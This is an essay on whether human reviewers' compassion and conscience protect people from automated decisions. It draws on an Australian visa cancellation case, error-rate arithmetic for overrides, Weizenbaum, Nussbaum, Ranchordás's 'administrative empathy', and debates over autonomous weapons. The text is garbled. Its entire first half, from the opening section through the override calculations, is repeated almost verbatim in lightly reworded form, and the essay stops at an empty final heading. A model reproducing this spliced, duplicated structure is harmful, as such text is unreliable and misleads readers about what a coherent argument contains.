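# Do human compassion and moral judgement protect people from automated decisions?

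## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments, courts and employers now leave many decisions about people to software, or have software produce a score or recommendation for an official to act on. People who worry about this often argue that a human should stay involved, because humans can feel compassion, notice when a rule is cruel in practice, and refuse to apply it. Whether people in that position do protect anyone is largely a question of fact.

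An Australian case shows why the answer isn't obvious. A man known publicly as Mr D was living in Australia with his wife and two children on a bridging visa, which let him stay while the government considered his application for protection. The Department of Home Affairs refused the application, Mr D appealed, and one division of the appeals tribunal sent the matter back for the department to reconsider. Three months later another division noted that it had no jurisdiction, because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded this finding but not the reason for it. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), that entry triggered the automatic cancellation of his visa in October 2023, under a rule meant for people whose appeals were legally defective. Mr D's employer suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months.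 His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Officials told Mr D to apply again, refused two new applications, and answered complaints by saying that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed". They granted the third application. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, found that the cancellation was unlawful and that the department had held all the information it needed to see this but had not checked it.

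People were involved in this process, and the family had told the department about the hardship, but that was not enough. However, the pressure from outside also came from people, a lawyer and a husband and wife who kept complaining.

In testable form, the claim that human compassion and moral judgement protect people from automated decisions has two parts. The first is that an automated system makes fewer or less severe wrongful decisions with a person involved than it would without that person. Anything that meets this part is a safeguard. The second is that the improvement comes at least partly from the person's moral capacities, which are the abilities to feel compassion or guilt, to see what is special in a case, and to act on conscience. Officials tend to make a looser claim. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*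 (2026), called human oversight essential to protect older people, alongside transparency and review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, however, warned in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

A careful clerk who catches a transposed digit has protected somebody, but compassion may have played no part. A study that measures only whether people fix errors is therefore more direct evidence that human review protects people than that compassion does.

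### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation on which the decision rests. This broad definition is close to the one in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers systems that assist or replace human judgement. A score that an officer sees before deciding is enough. Other authorities use narrower definitions. The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), keeps the term for solely automated decisions with significant effects. California's rules, as Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* describes them, cover decisions based solely on a system's output, without human involvement. Under those rules, a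 reviewer counts as involved only if that person can interpret the output, considers it along with other information, and has authority to change the decision.

Under a narrow definition, adding a suitable reviewer takes a system outside the rules, so the law already relies on the reviewer to do some good. A test needs the broad definition because it leaves open whether the reviewer does any good.

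Some systems apply fixed rules, which people write in advance and which always give the same result for the same entries. One such system cancelled Mr D's visa. Another is the Australian aged care tool, which uses a rules-based algorithm to sort older people into funding levels, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office. Fixed rules go wrong when the record is false or incomplete, or when the rule-writers did not foresee the case. An official who opens the file can often see the mistake. The Canadian directive excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. Mr D's case suggests that this exclusion may be too broad, because the software applied a migration regulation to a record that lacked the decisive fact.

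A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as missing a court date. Statisticians derive it from records of past cases. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017, which rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions and frequently followed the tool. Error is much harder to see with a score. If a score puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 30% and the defendant turns up, that does not show the score was wrong. The decision to detain can be mistaken, but to improve on it a reviewer generally has to know something relevant that the score leaves out, or weigh the known facts better.

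Language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, enter decisions less visibly, by summarising a file, drafting a recommendation or answering an official's question. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a claims officer at an insurer who asks an assistant whether a policy covers water damage, reads the answer and writes "not covered" on the file. Formally, the officer made that decision. They also invent a loan-servicing program that proposes collection or a freeze on accounts, with one person reviewing some three hundred proposals a day, or about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. The program guesses from names which account holders are women. In data constructed by Darapaneni and colleagues to illustrate the problem, it proposes adverse action against those accounts 6 percentage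 points more often than against other accounts at the same level of risk. A reviewer could find every proposal reasonable and never see the pattern.

### Feeling, conscience and where they could act

People who defend the protective claim often switch between the terms emotion, empathy, compassion and conscience. An emotion, such as fear, anger, pity or guilt, is a felt response to something and usually brings an urge to act. Empathy is sharing or understanding what another person feels. Compassion is concern for someone's suffering and a wish to relieve it. Conscience is a person's judgement of their own conduct as right or wrong, and their readiness to follow that judgement.

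An official who reads that Mr D's family has no income might feel upset (an emotion), imagine what it is like to be unable to pay the rent (empathy), want to help (compassion), or think it would be wrong to send the standard refusal without opening the file (conscience). A person can have one of these responses without the others. A fraudster may have plenty of empathy and no compassion, and an official who finds Mr D irritating may still check the file because they think it would be wrong not to. Even a sound argument that empathy is biased doesn't automatically apply to conscience.

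Discretion, the legal and practical freedom of an official or manager to decide a case on its particulars, differs from all four. Lawyers have long used the term equity for correcting a general rule where it gives an unjust result in a particular case. Equity requires someone who can see the injustice and has the discretion to act on it.

A person could protect others from automated decisions in three ways. The most direct is to decide the case themselves, using software for information at most. The second is human review, which means examining an automated output before or after it takes effect and sometimes replacing it with a different decision (an override). The third is to object. A caseworker might complain to managers or refuse to process a batch, or a lawyer, journalist, judge or ombudsman might take up the matter from outside.

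Most of the literature on human oversight is about review, and it divides reviewers by how close they are to individual cases. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish people who approve each decision from people who monitor a stream of decisions and step in on exceptions. The first group tends to start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and the second becomes less vigilant over time. People who look only at aggregate results notice harm to individuals late, but those results would show the pattern in the loan example. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* for several layers of oversight, in which some people correct single outputs and others watch the whole system and have the power to redesign it.

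Objectors can protect people without being better than the machine at judging many cases, because one well-founded objection can stop a program that is wrong in all of them. We can therefore learn little about whether objectors miss errors from evidence that reviewers do.

### From seeing a harm to correcting it

A human reviewer can protect people from automated decisions only if the reviewer sees the harm, cares about it, has the power to act, and, over many cases, corrects more wrong decisions than they introduce.

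The nearest published parallel comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three are together enough for moral responsibility, and so summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Caring, in the chain above, is a version of fitting intentions, though an overseer might have those from professional pride or fear of a lawsuit. The short chain could easily miss self-control, which can fail when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

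Each step can fail on its own. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, stops people from seeing the problem. Targets can make people care less, as when staff in Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme, were under pressure to issue large numbers of notices. A system's design can also deny people the power to act. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that assessors who use the aged care tool cannot change its result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

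Failures at each step also compound. If reviewers notice 80% of wrong outputs, care enough to act on 80% of those, and succeed in changing 80% of those, they correct about 51% of the wrong outputs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food-benefit programme, multiplies rates in the same way but uses AI to notice the errors. Its central assumptions are that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. In the simulation, a fifth of the flags are false alarms.

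The steps also influence one another, so multiplying them is a slight oversimplification. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system whose failure ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Taking away people's power may therefore weaken their sense of responsibility as well. Being separated from the people a decision affects would also weaken concern or responsibility, an effect called moral distance.

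### When overriding helps

Popular versions of the claim usually leave out the fourth step. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs, which creates errors.

Take a yes-or-no decision. The system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer overturns a share *d* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs the reviewer leaves alone plus the right outputs the reviewer spoils:

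final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if *e*·*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*.

Suppose a reviewer overturns half the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. If the system is wrong 40% of the time, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 200 of the 400 errors and spoils 30 of the 600 right outputs, so the error rate falls from 40% to 23%. If the system is wrong only 10% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 50 errors and spoils 45 right outputs. The error rate then falls only to 9.5%, a net reduction of five errors for 1,000 cases reviewed. If the reviewer overturns 10% of the right outputs instead of 5%, 90 are spoiled and the error rate rises to 14%.

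The break-even point is a system error rate of *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 9% for the first reviewer and 17% for the second. The reviewer makes things worse if the system's error rate is below that point. So a reviewer who protected people from a bad system can, without changing, start to do harm when the system improves.

In practice, *d* and *f* do change. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory treats how well someone can distinguish a signal from noise as separate from how readily they report one. I think this distinction is central to the question of compassion.

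## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments, courts and employers now leave many decisions about people to software, or have software produce a score or recommendation for an official to act on. A common response to worries about this is to keep a human involved, because people can feel compassion, notice when a rule has cruel results, and refuse to apply it. Whether people in that position do protect anyone is largely a question of fact.

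A case from Australia shows why the answer isn't obvious. A man known as Mr D lived there with his wife and two children on a bridging visa, which let him stay while the government considered his application for protection. The Department of Home Affairs refused the application, Mr D appealed, and one division of the appeals tribunal told the department to reconsider. Three months later, another division found that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded this finding but not the reason for it. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), that entry triggered an automatic cancellation of his visa in October 2023, under a rule meant for people whose appeals were legally defective. Mr D's employer suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months. His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's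 decision. Officials told Mr D to apply again, refused two new applications, and answered complaints by saying that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed". They granted the third application. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, found that the cancellation was unlawful and that the department had all the information it needed to see this but hadn't checked it.

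People were involved in this process, and the family had told them about the hardship, but that was not enough. However, other people (a lawyer, a husband and wife who kept complaining) pressed the matter from outside.

The protective claim has two testable parts. The first is that an automated system makes fewer or less severe wrongful decisions with a person involved than without one. The second is that this improvement comes at least partly from the person's moral capacities, meaning the abilities to feel compassion or guilt, to see what is special in a case, and to act on conscience. Anything that meets the first part is a safeguard. Officials tend to make a looser claim. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), called human oversight essential to protect older people, alongside transparency and review.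 But the European Data Protection Supervisor, in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), warned that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

The claim says that the protection comes from people's compassion and moral judgement. A careful clerk who catches a transposed digit has protected somebody, but compassion may have had nothing to do with it. A study that measures only whether people fix errors is therefore more direct evidence that human review protects people than that compassion does.

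### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation on which the decision rests. This broad definition is close to the one in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers systems that assist or replace human judgement. Software that only gives an officer a score to see before deciding is therefore included. Other authorities use narrower definitions. The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), applies the term only to solely automated decisions with significant effects. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, California's rules cover decisions based solely on a system's output, without human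 involvement. Under those rules, a reviewer counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, consider it along with other information, and have authority to change the decision.

Under a narrow definition, adding a suitable reviewer exempts a system from the rules entirely, so lawmakers are assuming that the reviewer does some good. The broad definition leaves open whether the reviewer helps, as a test must.

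Some systems apply fixed rules that people write in advance, so the same entries always give the same result. Mr D's cancellation came from such a system. The Australian aged care tool is another example, using a rules-based algorithm to sort older people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. Fixed rules go wrong when the record is false or incomplete, or when a case comes up that the rule-writers didn't foresee. An official who opens the file can often see the mistake. The Canadian directive leaves out software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. Mr D's case suggests that this exclusion may be too broad, because the software applied a migration regulation to a record that lacked the decisive fact.

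A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as missing a court date. Statisticians derive it from records of past cases. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and frequently followed the tool. Error is much harder to see with a score. If a score puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 30% and the defendant turns up, that doesn't show the score was wrong. The decision to detain can be wrong, but to improve on it a reviewer generally has to know something relevant that the score leaves out, or weigh the known facts better.

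Language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, enter decisions less visibly. They summarise a file, draft a recommendation or answer an official's question. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) imagine an insurance claims officer who asks an assistant whether a policy covers water damage, reads the answer and writes "not covered" on the file, so the record shows a human decision. They also imagine a loan-servicing program that proposes collection or a freeze on accounts. People review about three hundred of its proposals a day, which would give a single reviewer about a minute and a half for each. The program infers from names which account holders are women. In data constructed to illustrate the problem, it proposes adverse action against those accounts 6 percentage points more often than against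 others at the same level of risk. A reviewer could find each proposal reasonable and never see the pattern.

### Feeling, conscience and where they could act

People who defend the protective claim tend to use "emotion", "empathy", "compassion" and "conscience" interchangeably. An emotion, such as fear, anger, pity or guilt, is a felt response to something and usually brings an urge to act. Empathy is sharing or understanding what another person feels. Compassion is concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to relieve that suffering. Conscience is a person's judgement of their own conduct as right or wrong and their readiness to act on it.

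An official who reads that Mr D's family has no income might feel upset (emotion), imagine what it is like to be unable to pay the rent (empathy), or want to help (compassion). The official might also think it wrong to send the standard refusal without opening the file (conscience). A person can have some of these without the others. A fraudster may have plenty of empathy but no compassion, and an official who finds Mr D irritating may still check the file because conscience requires it. So even if empathy is biased, conscience is not necessarily biased too.

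Discretion, which is distinct from all four, is the legal and practical freedom of an official or manager to decide a case on its particulars. Lawyers have long used the word "equity" for correcting a general rule where it gives an unjust result in a particular case. Equity requires someone who can see the injustice and has the discretion to act on it.

A person could protect others from automated decisions in three ways. The most direct is to decide the case themselves, using software only for information, if at all. The second is human review, which means examining an automated output before or after it takes effect and sometimes replacing it with a different decision (an override). The third is to object. A caseworker can complain to managers or refuse to process a batch, or a lawyer, journalist or ombudsman can take up the matter from outside.

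Much of the literature on human oversight concerns review, and it divides reviewers by how closely they work with individual cases. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish people who approve each decision, and tend to rubber-stamp when the volume is high, from people who monitor a stream of decisions and step in on exceptions, and become less vigilant over time. People who look only at aggregate results notice harm to individuals late, but those results are also where the pattern in the loan example would show up. For similar reasons, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, want several layers of oversight, with some people correcting single outputs and others watching the whole system with the power to redesign it.

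Objectors don't need to be better than the machine at judging individual cases to protect people. One well-founded objection can stop a program that is wrong in every case, so a finding that reviewers miss errors is weak evidence about how effective objectors are.

### From seeing a harm to correcting it

To protect anyone, a reviewer must see the harm, care about it, have the power to act, and, over many cases, correct more decisions than they make worse.

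*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest published parallel. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. It also argues that the first three are jointly enough for moral responsibility, and so equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Caring, in the chain above, is a version of fitting intentions, though an overseer might also have those from professional pride or fear of a lawsuit. The self-control condition covers jobs so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which the chain could easily miss.

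Any of these steps can fail on its own. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, stops people from seeing a problem. Targets can stop them from caring about it, as the EDPS thinks happened in Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme. A system can also be designed so that people have no power to act. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that assessors who use the aged care tool cannot change its result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

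Failures at each step also compound. If reviewers notice 80% of wrong outputs, care enough to act on 80% of those, and succeed in changing 80% of those, they correct about 51% of the wrong outputs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food-benefit programme, has a similar structure, except that software does the noticing. If AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, they fix 64% of the detectable errors. A fifth of the flags are false alarms, which reviewers also have to check.

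The steps also influence one another, so simple multiplication is not quite accurate. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people did an oversight task involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. Taking away people's power may therefore also weaken their sense of responsibility. It may also weaken through moral distance, in which people feel less concern or responsibility when something separates them from those a decision affects.

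### When overriding helps

Popular versions of the claim usually leave out the fourth step. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs, which creates errors.

Take a yes-or-no decision. The system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer overturns a share *d* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs the reviewer leaves alone plus the right outputs the reviewer spoils:

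final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if *e*·*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*.

Suppose a reviewer overturns half of a system's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. If the system is wrong 40% of the time, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 200 of the 400 errors and spoils 30 of the 600 right outputs. The error rate falls from 40% to 23%. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 50 errors and spoils 45 right outputs. The error rate falls only to 9.5%, a net reduction of five errors in 1,000 reviewed cases. If the reviewer instead overturns 10% of this system's right outputs, they spoil 90 and the error rate rises from 10% to 14%.

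The break-even point is a system error rate of *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 9% for the first reviewer and 17% for the second. Below that rate, the reviewer makes the decisions worse overall. A reviewer who protected people from a bad system can therefore start to harm them when the system improves, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

In practice *d* and *f* vary, and the effect of compassion depends on how it changes each of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, which treats people's ability to tell a signal from noise separately from their readiness to report one. Compassion might make a reviewer read the file more closely. If that raises *d* to 70% and leaves *f* at 5%, the error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. But compassion might instead make the reviewer readier to overturn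 any harsh decision, deserved or not. If *d* is 70% and *f* is 20%, the error rate rises from 10% to 21%.

There is also evidence that *d* can be low where reviewers are most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 test items on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right. On the items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. These were test items, not decisions about anyone's life, so compassion had little opportunity to affect people's answers.

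Checking also takes time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers had an AI reviewer check drafts, with each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so full checking saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but the same calculation applies to an office deciding how much staff time to spend on review.

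Some errors do more harm than others, which the counts above leave out. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are decisions to stop a family's benefit, 10% of them are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 50 wrong decisions but reverses 90 correct ones. Each correction restores a family's income, while each mistaken reversal pays a family that wasn't entitled. If restoring the income matters more than 1.8 times as much as avoiding the undue payment, the review does more good than harm even though it raises the error rate. In other settings the reviewer's mistakes matter more, for instance when a reviewer dismisses a correct warning that a child is in danger. The result also depends on what counts as "wrong". When an official bends a valid rule to spare someone an unjust result, the change is an error by the rulebook's standard but a correction by the standard of equity.

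Finally, to count as a safeguard, human review only has to do better than the same system running without the person. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, synergy, in which human and machine together do better than either alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court judgments against defendants who had not responded, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. That is a good reason for a court to give its reviewers the assistant, but to learn whether the reviewers protect anyone, the court would need to compare them with the assistant working alone.

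Without automation, a clerk might have cancelled Mr D's visa by hand from the same incomplete entry, quite possibly making the same mistake. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the department review how it records tribunal outcomes and whether it has enough safeguards around the automation.

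## The case that compassion and conscience protect people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed an early and influential version of the claim that compassion and conscience protect people after watching people confide in ELIZA, a program he had written in the mid-1960s. ELIZA held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that ELIZA looked up each word the user typed in a dictionary of keywords and applied the rules attached to any it found, mostly to turn the user's words back into a question. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind. A user who typed that everybody laughed at them might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking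 of".

People's reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room, he recalled in a passage reproduced in *Weizenbaums secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024). Some therapists suggested using such programs to automate therapy, according to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*. Many readers also thought ELIZA was a general solution to getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum thought no general solution was possible because everyday speech depends so heavily on context, as Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines*.

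In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Deciding is computation. Once someone has fixed the goals and the weights, a programmer can write a procedure that gives the answer. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, choosing comes from judgement, which can take in emotion and compare unlike things without first turning each into a number. A housing officer who weighs a tenant's arrears against the fact that the tenant's son is about to sit his exams is choosing in this sense, unless the office assigns points to both.

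Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks". Even when a machine reached a correct answer, it would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He reasoned that no computer can confront human problems in human terms. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum* includes his remark that a computer's intelligence, however great, must remain "alien to genuine human problems and concerns".

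Taken alone, this is closer to the view that people are owed a human decision as a matter of dignity than to an argument that they are safer with one, since Weizenbaum grants that the machine may be right. But he also made two claims about consequences, which Berry quotes. In 1972 he wrote that when a machine gives the answer, no human is responsible for it any longer, which leaves "no basis on which one can challenge" it. In the 1976 book he called the belief that technology is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". If he was right, automation makes wrongful decisions harder to contest and makes the people nearby less likely to try.

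Weizenbaum also applied his contrast between judgement and calculation to people. He quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt on policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". A clerk who cancelled Mr D's visa from the incomplete entry, without opening the file, would have been calculating too. So even on Weizenbaum's view, whether a human decision-maker protects people depends on what that person does. His successors have described at least four things that a feeling person might do.

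### Noticing what matters

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements of value. Someone who grieves registers the loss of a person who mattered to them, and someone who is afraid registers a threat to something they care about. On this account, compassion is a source of information. Nussbaum complained in 1991 that economic thinking about policy is "blind to the qualitative richness of the perceptible world", and feeling is one way people perceive that richness.

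Suppose a woman writes to a benefits office asking if her payment could arrive two days earlier, and mentions that she is trying to make her insulin last. Software that sorts letters by type of request would file hers under payment dates. A caseworker who felt alarmed would phone her. The alarm comes before any reasoning about what she is entitled to, and it draws the caseworker's attention to her shortage of insulin, which the form has no box for.

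Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, build a longer argument on Nussbaum's account. They take from the philosopher Soran Reader the idea that needs are requirements without which our very being is at risk, and they argue that needs give rise to values, which give rise to emotions. For example, people need relationships, so they value trust, and so an untrustworthy person feels different to them from a trustworthy one. Because an AI system has no body and no needs of this kind, they conclude that it cannot feel human moral and relational values or reason according to them. They allow that people might partly delegate reasoning about instrumental values, such as economic ones. They apply the argument to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

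It is doubtful that software can't reason about needs just because it has none. A male midwife can reason well about labour. Danielsen and Roeser could reply that he has at least known pain and fear and can reason from those, whereas software has no such experience to reason from. That is a fair reply about understanding, but it doesn't settle whether software without such understanding would also miss the insulin, which somebody could test.

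A second difficulty is that if emotions are judgements, they can be false. An official who feels uneasy about a claimant's accent is wrongly perceiving the accent as important. Critics such as the psychologist Paul Bloom argue that empathy in particular goes wrong in predictable ways. This is consistent with Nussbaum's account, which gives a reason to pay attention to feelings and then check them, though a busy office may not have time to do so.

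Danielsen and Roeser also want people to draw on emotion much earlier, when an organisation is considering whether to use a system. Standard risk assessment multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its severity, and they argue that this leaves out justice, autonomy and much of what makes a life go well. They recommend using works of art to help people feel what is at stake. Compassion at that stage could protect everyone the system would have dealt with, including people whose files no official would have opened.

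### Correcting a rule that misfires

A caseworker may notice that something is wrong and find that the rule has no exception for it. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. He attributed this to the variety of human affairs rather than to the lawgiver. Equity means correcting the law to match what the lawgiver would have said if present. Aristotle compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

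In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle describes a law that sets a penalty for wounding someone with an iron instrument. If a man wearing an iron ring hits another man, he is guilty of the more serious offence by the letter of the law, even though the people who wrote it weren't thinking of rings.

Nussbaum argues in *Equity and Mercy* (1993) that a judge who looks closely at how someone came to do wrong, much as a reader follows a character through a novel, will often find pressures and bad luck that make a harsh penalty seem out of place. Mercy goes further than correcting the rule, because a merciful judge can accept that the rule applies and that the person broke it knowingly, and still impose less than the rule allows. A cold but conscientious lawyer might be very good at working out what the lawgiver would have wanted, since that is mostly an intellectual exercise. Mercy seems to depend more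 on compassion, because nothing in the rule or its purpose requires it.

One of the best arguments that compassion and conscience protect people is that legislators write rules knowing that officials will apply them, and may be relying on those officials not to enforce a harsh rule where it would be absurd. When an agency has software apply the same rule, the rule becomes harsher, even though its wording is the same and the software works as designed. Assessors using the Australian aged care tool cannot change its results, so they cannot make this kind of exception.

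An official who is free to bend a rule for the man with the ring can also bend it for a friend. Aristotle's standard offers some control over this, since an official can be asked to explain what the lawgiver would have wanted, but mercy offers less. A defender of equity therefore still has to show that the good departures from the rules outweigh the bad ones.

### Forgiving honest mistakes

Often the record is complete and the rule is sensible, but the person has filled in the form wrongly. In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2022) argues that officials who met the public face to face sometimes excused a first mistake or an oversight, and that automated government is losing this leniency. The loss most affects the people who are most likely to make mistakes, such as those who have a disability, poor literacy or few digital skills, or who are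 grieving. She cites MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, which researchers found was more likely than a human to treat small mistakes as signs of fraud.

A shop assistant might enter his monthly wage in a box meant for his weekly wage. A clerk who sees that he apparently earns as much as a surgeon will probably guess what happened. A program that compares the entry with tax records will find a large discrepancy, and if its designers have programmed it to treat large discrepancies as fraud, it will issue a penalty.

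Ranchordás proposes a duty of "administrative empathy", which would require public authorities to gather multiple perspectives on what citizens need and to keep their dealings with government meaningful and inclusive. The duty would first apply when authorities decide whether to automate a service and how to design it. She wants pre-filled forms and platforms that suit people with different abilities, help for those who struggle with them, and a right to meaningful contact with government. After a decision, authorities would have to collect information that the automated system had ignored, or that was missing because the person couldn't cope with the technology. In limited circumstances, they could then forgive a good-faith mistake and give the person a second chance. Courts and tribunals hearing appeals would have a similar duty under narrower conditions.

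France, one of the countries she compares, passed such a law in 2018. It generally lets someone who breaks an administrative rule for the first time, in good faith, correct the mistake without a penalty.

Ranchordás's article supports the claim about compassion less directly than its title suggests. By empathy she means the ability to understand a situation from other people's perspectives, and she says she doesn't want to fill the law with emotion or regular exceptions. Much of what she asks for could be written as a rule and then automated. Software can send a reminder before it stops a payment, or waive the penalty for a first discrepancy below a certain sum, and it would do so for everyone, including people a clerk would have found annoying. She describes the forgiveness people received before automation as occasional. Software can't easily judge whether someone acted in good faith when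 the evidence in their file conflicts.

### Being reluctant to do harm

The last mechanism is guilt, which requires no special insight into anyone's case. People expect to feel guilty if they hurt someone who has done nothing wrong, and this makes them slower to do it.

In October 2008 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, stopped carrying out evictions from foreclosed properties. His deputies had valid court orders, but they kept arriving at homes where the tenants had paid their rent and didn't know that the landlord had defaulted on the mortgage. Dart objected that lenders hadn't checked who was living in the buildings, and he refused to resume evictions until they did.

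An objector only has to find the work intolerable and be in a position to stop it. A harmful policy normally needs many people to carry it out, and any of them might refuse, complain or at least work slowly. Software issues the ten-thousandth eviction notice in the same way as the first. On this argument, automation is most dangerous when the policy is wrong, because it removes the people whose reluctance would have held the policy back.

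Human Rights Watch made the same argument about weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), its report on machines that could select and attack targets without human intervention. It argued that compassion and a reluctance to kill restrain soldiers from harming civilians, and that a fully autonomous weapon would have neither. A dictator who orders an army to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers will refuse, but would not have that worry with robots.

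Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, disagrees. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, rage and a desire for revenge, which machines don't feel. A machine also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is identified. Arkin points to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report it.

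Human Rights Watch and Arkin largely describe different dangers. A soldier's refusal protects people when the order is wrong, while a machine's lack of anger protects them when the order is lawful but a soldier would be tempted to go beyond it. The same distinction applies in a welfare office, where the equivalent of rage would usually be irritation, prejudice or tiredness. Conscience can help a lot if most of the harm comes from bad policies that officials carry out correctly, but removing officials may help if most of it comes from decent policies that they apply badly. Neither argument shows how common each situation is.

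Arkin and a colleague also designed software to restrain an armed robot without giving it feelings. The software has a variable they called guilt, which increases when the robot causes more damage than it should have. As the variable passes set thresholds, the software shuts down the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

### Whether a system that feels nothing decides worse

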